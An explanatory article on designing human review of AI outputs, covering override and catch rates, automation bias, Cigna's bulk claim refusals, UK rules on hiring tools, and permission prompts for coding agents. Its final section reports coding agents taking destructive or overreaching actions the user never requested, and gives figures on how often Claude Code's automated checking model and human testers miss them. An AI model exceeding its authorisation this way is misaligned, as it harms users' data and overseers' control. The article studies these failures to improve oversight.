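# Designing human review of AI outputs: two-level review, reviewer rotation and spot audits

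## What human review is meant to do, and when it counts as meaningful

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and has the power to approve, change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. The output might be a recommendation to refuse an insurance claim, a possible face match, a score on a mammogram or a block of code. Organisations use human review because AI systems make mistakes that a knowledgeable person may notice, and because somebody has to answer for decisions that affect others. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

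Researchers mostly write about "human oversight", a slightly broader idea that includes supervising the whole system as well as single outputs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and they find mixed evidence on whether it does. In some settings operators have spotted automated systems' errors, but in others they have let errors through or overruled accurate outputs. They also note how odd it is that organisations often adopt an AI system because it should outperform human experts, then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes.

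### Before release, during operation, afterwards

The point at which a person steps in limits what review can achieve. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described the main options at a 2025 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar, reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). With approval before release ("human in the loop"), an output has no effect until a person accepts it. With monitoring ("human on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In an audit, a person examines outputs that have already taken effect. Audits may cover every output but more often cover a sample, and some happen only after an affected person complains.

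Approval gives the best protection in principle, since an error that the reviewer catches harms nobody. But reviewing time grows in proportion to the number of outputs, and correct outputs have to wait along with wrong ones. Monitoring removes the wait but depends on the reviewer noticing trouble and acting in time, which may be impossible. When a working group at Dagstuhl sketched a remote supervisor for a fleet of driverless cars, it left time-critical decisions to the vehicles.

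An audit comes too late to prevent the harm it finds. For this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards real-time review as the most consequential kind. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also raises a fairness problem with reviewing only a sample, since an error in a case outside it may go unnoticed, with no obvious route to redress. An audit can still provide an estimate of how often the whole arrangement goes wrong, which approval cannot do because a reviewer who misses an error does not know there was one.

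### What the override rate hides

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, catches half of the errors, and mistakenly stops 1% of the correct outputs.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer releases it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 10 (false alarms) | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

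(One per cent of 980 is 9.8, which the table rounds to 10.)

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The other 10 are misses. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, whether or not they were wrong, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The distinction between catches and false alarms comes from signal detection, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to reviewers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

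The override rate is by far the easiest of these figures to collect, because any system that logs approvals and rejections already contains it. But it provides very little information about the reviewer. A flawless reviewer, who rejects only the 20 wrong outputs, has an override rate of 2%. So does someone who rejects every fiftieth output without reading it, and who catches on average less than one of the 20 errors.

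A little algebra shows why. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs stopped by mistake, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When errors are rare (*e* is small), the catch rate has little effect on the override rate. In the example, the override rate rises only from about 1% to about 3% when the reviewer catches every error instead of none.

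Changes in the override rate are no easier to interpret. Suppose the AI system improves, so that 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong instead of 20. The same reviewer, working as before, now overrides about 12 outputs in 1,000. But the override rate would drop to the same level if the system stayed the same and the reviewer's catch rate fell from 50% to about 13%. A manager who sees only the falling rate cannot tell whether the system has improved or the reviewer has stopped paying attention. The EDPS gives a real example of this ambiguity, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, but that percentage alone does not show whether they did so out of well-placed trust or deference.

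To calculate a catch rate, an organisation needs some outputs whose correctness it knows independently of the reviewer. It can add seeded test items, which are cases with a known answer, to the reviewer's queue. Or it can run a spot audit, in which someone checks a sample of outputs, usually after release, to estimate the error rate.

### When review counts as meaningful

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", and contrasts it with a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It defines *effective* oversight separately, as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, and little seems to hang on the difference. On either reading a signature is not enough. (The EDPS offers no legal interpretation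 here. Whether the law still treats a decision as automated after a person has signed it off is a separate question, and a pressing one for insurance claims and job applications.)

Taken literally, the definition is demanding. The reviewer in the table cut the share of wrong outputs among those released from 2% to about 1%, but half of the reviewer's interventions were false alarms, because there were 49 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. If stopping a correct output does as much damage as releasing a wrong one, the reviewer achieved nothing, because there were 20 mistakes both before and after review. If a false alarm causes a few minutes' delay and a missed error causes somebody to lose their benefits, the same reviewer is well worth paying. The test therefore requires a judgment about how much harm each kind of mistake does. It also requires a comparison, and Langer and colleagues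 report that one of the Dagstuhl working groups proposed measuring how an AI system performs with and without oversight.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to change the outcome. How much a reviewer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing a tool's ranking of university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. Reviewers lack this power if the stop button is broken or their workplace ignores their decisions by default. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local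 managers discouraged or forbade this. Powerlessness may also affect how people see their own part in events. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This finding does not show whether powerless reviewers catch fewer errors.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would follow from an intervention. It doesn't require perfect knowledge, and extra information doesn't always help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Incorrect machine recommendations made their choices less accurate when the recommendations came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

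Self-control means that the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep lacks it, and so does someone whose job is so uneventful that their mind inevitably wanders. The condition therefore applies to the job as much as to the employee. In its version of the list, the EDPS replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Self-control is the more useful condition for anyone designing review work, because agency is much closer to causal power and leaves out attention.

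A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Ill will can prevent this, but so can incentives. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override, and doubts that they could justify one, may simply accept the output.

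These conditions come from conceptual argument, not measurement. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on context, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Their list therefore cannot be used to decide whether a catch rate of 50% is acceptable, but it can help explain why a catch rate is low.

### Why capable people miss errors

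Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues developed the idea during the 1990s in research for NASA on cockpit automation. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her report to the agency, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none.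 These errors are troubling because the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Telling reviewers that an AI system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent automation bias. The students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so the experiment gives little support for removing the aid. The participants were undergraduates at a desktop computer, so the exact figures should not be applied to professionals.

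The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection performance as people spend longer watching for rare events. Research on it began when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study radar watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Mackworth published the work in 1948 as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, which Shalev (2022) revisited in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Reading an insurance file is a richer task than watching a dial, so half an hour is not a universal limit, but the finding is a reason to consider how long reviewers have been working as well as how skilled they are.

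The EDPS notes that when a system seldom fails visibly, its operators become less vigilant over time. Sterz and colleagues explain this partly through "learned carelessness", which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described. When a system is usually right, a reviewer can reasonably direct their attention elsewhere. They skip a check, nothing bad happens, and the next check becomes easier to skip. Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day will see two errors daily if 2% are wrong, but only about one every ten working days if 0.1% are wrong. If they miss that one, they may never learn of it unless somebody tells them. Making an AI system more accurate can therefore lower the share of remaining errors that reviewers catch. A similar problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests after many similar and mostly harmless ones. It is a familiar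 complaint about coding agents that ask permission for each action.

### Choices open to the designer

An organisation can do little to change human attention, but it can decide who reviews outputs, what reviewers see first, how many items they get, and who checks their work.

Choosing reviewers involves considering their expertise, their interests and how many are needed. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness in an AI hiring tool but is also responsible for inviting only the best candidates, and may find that these duties conflict. Under a two-person rule, two people must separately confirm an output before anyone acts on it. If reviewers disagree, the decision goes to arbitration by a third person or a panel. A two-level review saves effort by giving only some outputs a second check, usually those with higher stakes or estimated risk.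 Organisations can also rotate reviewers, either within a shift to keep them fresh or over months to keep them from growing too close to the people whose system they are checking.

Seeing a machine's answer first can anchor a reviewer's judgment. A judge who sees a "high risk" score before reading the case tends to notice the evidence that supports it. The alternative is to show reviewers the AI output only after they have reached a view. Sterz and colleagues think this is promising, though they note that people are less willing to accept systems that force them to think first.

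The number of items determines how much time each one gets. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants in four workshops had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or the kinds of mistake they expected the system to make. Risk routing formalises this approach by using a rule or score to decide how much review each output receives. Its weakness is that an error rated as safe gets little or no scrutiny. Reviewers' workload can be measured by utilisation, the share of their available time that incoming work takes up. As utilisation nears 100%, the queue grows or the checks get shorter.

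Somebody also has to check the reviewers, and seeded test items and spot audits are two ways to do it. Seeded items measure the catch rate directly, but only for errors that resemble the planted ones. Spot audits find the errors that occur in practice, but they need large samples when errors are rare. About 1% of the outputs released by the reviewer in the table are wrong, so a random sample of 100 released outputs would contain no errors more than a third of the time.

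## Insurance claims and job applications: decisions signed off in bulk

A person can sign a decision, and so take formal responsibility for it, without having thought about it. This is more likely when one person signs thousands of decisions. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed refusals of medical claims on this scale, and some British hiring managers reject job applicants in much the same way.

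### How Cigna's doctors refused claims

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse typically screened the claim before a company doctor reviewed it. It therefore made more sense to pay for cheap tests. Cigna changed this with PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular diagnoses. Software compares the codes on each bill with the list, and Cigna automatically pays if they match. Otherwise, the software marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs it off.

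ProPublica published its investigation with The Capitol Forum in March 2023. According to internal documents ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to sign 50 refusals.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At a minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, enough to occupy about 15 doctors full-time for two months. Cigna's estimates for one test suggest it could have afforded this. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A minute of a doctor's time would have cost less than that, while a conventional review would have cost a few hundred dollars.

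Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It told the reporters that they were "incorrect" to describe PxDx as a way for doctors to reject claims without examining them, and Cigna (2023) issued a public defence that July. Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. The patient has already had the treatment, and the provider can appeal or resubmit the bill with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing from May, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said that its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim, but did not say that they open the patient's medical records.

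PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI system, but the doctors are in the same position as anyone who signs off a machine's recommendations. A list produced by matching codes should also be easier to check than most.

### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, to determine whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

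The ruling was a partial win for the patients. Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. The claims that survived allege unfair competition and a breach of Cigna's duty to run the plans in members' interests. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling did not establish how carefully the doctors worked.

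By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). At the end of October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The August timetable gives Cigna until January 2027 to respond, and the court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure comes from internal documents. Cigna contests it, and it has not yet been tested at trial.

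### Hiring managers who read only the high scorers

In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. A typical tool analyses a candidate's written answers or skills tests and produces a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter chose for qualities such as adaptability. Managers then look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage.

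*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes evidence suggesting that the tools did more than support managers' decisions, although most of the employers believed that was all they did. In one of its case studies, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicks the button, the ICO regards those red rejections as solely automated.

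In the same recruitment process, a manager can weigh up one applicant's answers while the tool in effect rejects another applicant alone. The manager may notice that the tool has overrated a weak candidate when reading the application or at interview. But nobody reads the application of a strong candidate the tool has underrated, so the employer never finds out what it missed. The review therefore protects the employer from bad hires much better than it protects applicants from unfair rejection.

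Some employers reject applicants without even a manager's sign-off. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, which sells background checks, so the percentage is best treated as a rough indication.

### How much involvement the law expects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The article doesn't define "solely", so an employer could argue that it doesn't cover a decision that someone approved with one click.

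The UK inherited this article and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into statute the ICO's existing view that token involvement does not count.

The reform also made it easier to use solely automated decisions lawfully. Organisations can generally make them if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health information. For many British employers, meaningful human involvement now affects which duties they have more than whether they may use the tool.

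The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives what it calls a non-exhaustive list of criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also take account of the relevant data and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. These criteria resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. But the list has no counterpart to their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, so it does not directly address a reviewer who is exhausted or whose bonus depends on speed.

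A reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO adds that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, since it happens long before anyone decides a real case. Spot audits can still be used to measure errors.

The ICO published this version as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026. It was still a draft in mid-July, so employers should treat it as the regulator's current view and check for a final version before relying on the details.

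### Seconds, overrides and batches

Neither the statute nor the draft guidance sets a numerical threshold for distinguishing real review from rubber-stamping. Such a threshold could be based on the time spent per case, the override rate or the use of batch approval.

**Time per case** is the most useful of the three. People read roughly four words a second, so a reviewer can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Nobody could compare two codes with a coverage policy in that time. A very short time can therefore rule out individual review, but a long time can't prove that review took place, because the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else.

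Review times can also vary widely around an average. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim in 50 and no time on the other 49 would average 1.2 seconds per claim. An auditor should ask for the full distribution of review times and check whether the log records the time spent on each case or the batch's total time divided by the number of cases.

Review speed becomes a less reliable measure once managers use it as a target. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor who decided requests for critical care, said her bosses told her to work faster or risk dismissal. She also alleged that review speed influenced raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. A minimum review time would be just as easy to game, since a reviewer can wait before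 clicking.

**The override rate** is ambiguous for the reasons given earlier, and PxDx adds another. If the doctor sees only the codes that the software has already compared, there may be nothing to disagree with, so even a rate of zero would be hard to interpret. Cigna's account gives a 94% approval figure, but no doctor reviews those claims. It does not include the share of the remaining 6% that doctors decided to pay after all, which is the override rate.

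Managers can also hold override rates down. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation. Its internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The newsletter campaigns against such practices, and the litigation continues. Under such a target, low override rates would reflect how free staff were to disagree more than how closely they paid attention.

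In hiring, an overall rate can make nominal review look adequate. Suppose a tool rates 200 applicants green and 800 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green application and invites 50 of those candidates to interview, but spends three seconds on each red one and rejects all 800.

| | Applicants | Time per application | Manager departs from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 5 minutes | 150 (75%) |
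| Red | 800 | 3 seconds | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | about 1 minute | 150 (15%) |

Four-fifths of the applicants got no real review, even though an average review time of one minute and an override rate of 15% would reassure most auditors. The 15% may also overstate how often the manager disagreed with the tool, because some of the 150 may have missed out only because there were 50 interview places. Auditors need to see both measures broken down by what the tool recommended.

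A reviewer who approves 50 cases with one click may still have judged each one separately, provided the screen shows the relevant facts of every case and lets the reviewer pull any of them out. That is impossible if the screen shows only a count and a button. Banning batch approval would not make reviewers consider each case, because the manager in the ICO's case study could reject red candidates one at a time with no more thought. Batching is still useful evidence when combined with review times. Ten seconds for 50 refusals leaves a fifth of a second for each, which is too short for separate judgments however good the screen is.

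### When a quick signature is enough

Ronald Hirsch, a physician who has worked as a medical necessity reviewer, defends Cigna in RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. He compares Cigna's process to payroll: he never assumed that the chief executive had personally checked his paycheck, because he knew that the payroll system calculated it. Cigna publishes the diagnoses for which it will pay for a given test, and its system refuses claims that don't match.

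He also criticises ProPublica's main example, in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. An independent reviewer later overturned the refusal, noting that the test had confirmed a deficiency. Hirsch objects that a reviewer should judge a test by what the doctor knew when ordering it. ProPublica also did not publish the diagnosis codes on the bill, so readers can't tell whether Cigna applied its own policy correctly.

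This is a good argument where the rule settles the case, because a longer look would change nothing. The ICO similarly says that when a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, a system that declines other cards is only applying that human decision. But if a rule settles every case, the doctor's signature adds nothing either, and the insurer could drop it and describe the refusals as automatic. The difficulty for Cigna is that the plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna compares PxDx with Medicare, the public insurance programme, which refuses wrongly coded claims without involving a doctor. ProPublica counters that Medicare's automatic system does not reject payment on medical grounds.

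The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a diagnosis code is enough to decide that a test was unnecessary, which an audit could investigate. An auditor could draw a random sample of signed refusals, including those nobody appealed, and give independent doctors the full medical records as they stood when the patient's doctor ordered the test. The independent doctors should not know the test result or Cigna's decision. If they would have refused all of 300 sampled claims, the true share of wrong refusals is probably below 1%, and quick signatures are doing little harm. If they would have paid 30, Cigna is signing wrong refusals that a proper review could have stopped.

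Appeals are a poor substitute for this sample. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all refusals. Resubmissions may be more revealing. If providers often correct a code and then get paid, many of the original refusals were for paperwork mistakes, not unnecessary tests.

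A sample of this kind tests only the rule. Seeding the batches with claims whose codes do match the list would test the reviewer. A doctor who is reading the codes will stop at least some of these claims, so one who signs every batch unchanged is not reviewing them. Logging which parts of the file the doctor opened would also help.

The defence of quick approval applies to far fewer decisions in hiring. If a driving job requires a licence, software can safely reject applicants who don't have one. But adaptability is a matter of judgment, and a low score for it is not enough to reject someone. An employer can test its tool by mixing some red applications in with the green ones, hiding the scores, and counting how many of the red candidates a manager would invite. Even if the tool does well, the employer still has to choose between two options under the ICO's approach. It can have somebody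 consider every application, which at three minutes each would add 40 hours for the 800 red candidates in the example. Or it can accept that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards, which is cheaper but depends on rejected applicants challenging a decision they may know little about.

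## Coding agents: asking a person to approve every action

In a test with 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command, even though developers who work with a coding agent usually decide on one action at a time. Deciding this way ought to make real review easier than it was for Cigna's doctors, who could sign 50 refusals in about ten seconds.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and takes actions on a computer, such as installing software or deleting files. Developers can review finished code before they use it, as a section below describes. But an action can destroy data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so many agents ask for permission before acting.

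### How Claude Code asks

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, which was the default until August 2026, it asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these prompts. Users could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, but that takes work to set up and maintain. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

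Many users chose convenience over approving every action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either used the mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost anything.

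When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them, an override rate of 3%. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully they looked or whether they trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

Other evidence points towards inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used a range of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully checked the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%, against 43% of those who didn't), so a lack of warnings is probably not the main problem. These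 figures come from volunteers' reports of their own habits, and don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

Some prompts are also hard to review, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

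### The automated check

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an optional research preview in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now lists it as the starting mode on every plan. One exception is organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where sessions still start in Manual mode.

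Auto mode is a form of risk routing. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead unchecked. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can inspect them afterwards. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the checking model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation might mislead it.

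The check has two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking, and in the second the model reasons more carefully about whatever the first blocked. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But because the second stage can only release actions that the first one blocked, it may also let through some that should have stayed blocked. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

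When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry rather than an interruption for a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the testers stopped

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command as a seeded test item, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command appeared only in the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage.

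The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
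| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as working faster.

The low initial catch rate matters more than the decline from fatigue. Even at their best, testers let through about five dangerous commands in six. If breaks or rotation had kept everyone as alert as they were at the start, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

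Sending more actions to a person can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can have the worse outcome because each request uses up attention. In the testers' results, a person who sees few prompts stops 17% of the dangerous actions they review, while someone who has already answered 50 prompts stops 5%. If a system kept prompts few by referring only half of the dangerous actions, its reviewer would stop 8.5% of the total. Both rates are low, but 8.5% is still more than the 5% stopped when the system refers everything to someone who has already answered 50 prompts.

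### Using both

Adding human approval to the automated check brings back every prompt but stops very few additional commands. Together, the check and the testers stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

People stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the check also stopped (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 (13.6%), and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. The commands that the check missed were therefore harder than average for people to catch too. The section on face identification gives a formula for this correlation.

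The overlap is the smaller part of the problem, though, because even sixteen extra catches would not have justified all those prompts. A reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands, with errors independent of the check's, would have stopped about 70 of the 116 and raised the combined catch rate to almost 96%. The result is therefore a good argument against adding an inattentive reviewer, but it doesn't show that a better one would be useless.

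The experiment also didn't test the combination directly, because the testers worked without the check. A person who knew that software had already approved a command might look at it even less carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If the 116 misses involved only a few of them, the overlap could be quite different with another set.

### How far to trust these results

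Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. The company reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. The testers were paid to complete tasks in a test environment rather than working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose own customer database was at risk. Their level of expertise is also unclear. The announcement calls them "professional testers", but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, reproduces a chart from it whose caption calls them "paid developers".

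The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The earlier 0.4% figure suggests that auto mode raises few false alarms, but it comes from another version of the check and a different set of actions.

Clearly dangerous commands may also be the easy cases. The 52 overreaching actions in the earlier test came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some work as permission for a destructive step that the user never mentioned. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people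 who carefully review every action.

Its figures from real use are encouraging but no more conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

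Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an April stress test of auto mode, but the test concerns the check, not human reviewers, and predates the August version.

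*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest independent experiment on people. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions involving email, travel and money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the testers' catch rate.

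Yan's study is not a failed replication, because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and overreach was common. Some of the overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, was also fairly harmless, and people may have approved it because they liked the idea. Still, the result suggests that 13.6% is not a natural limit on human review.

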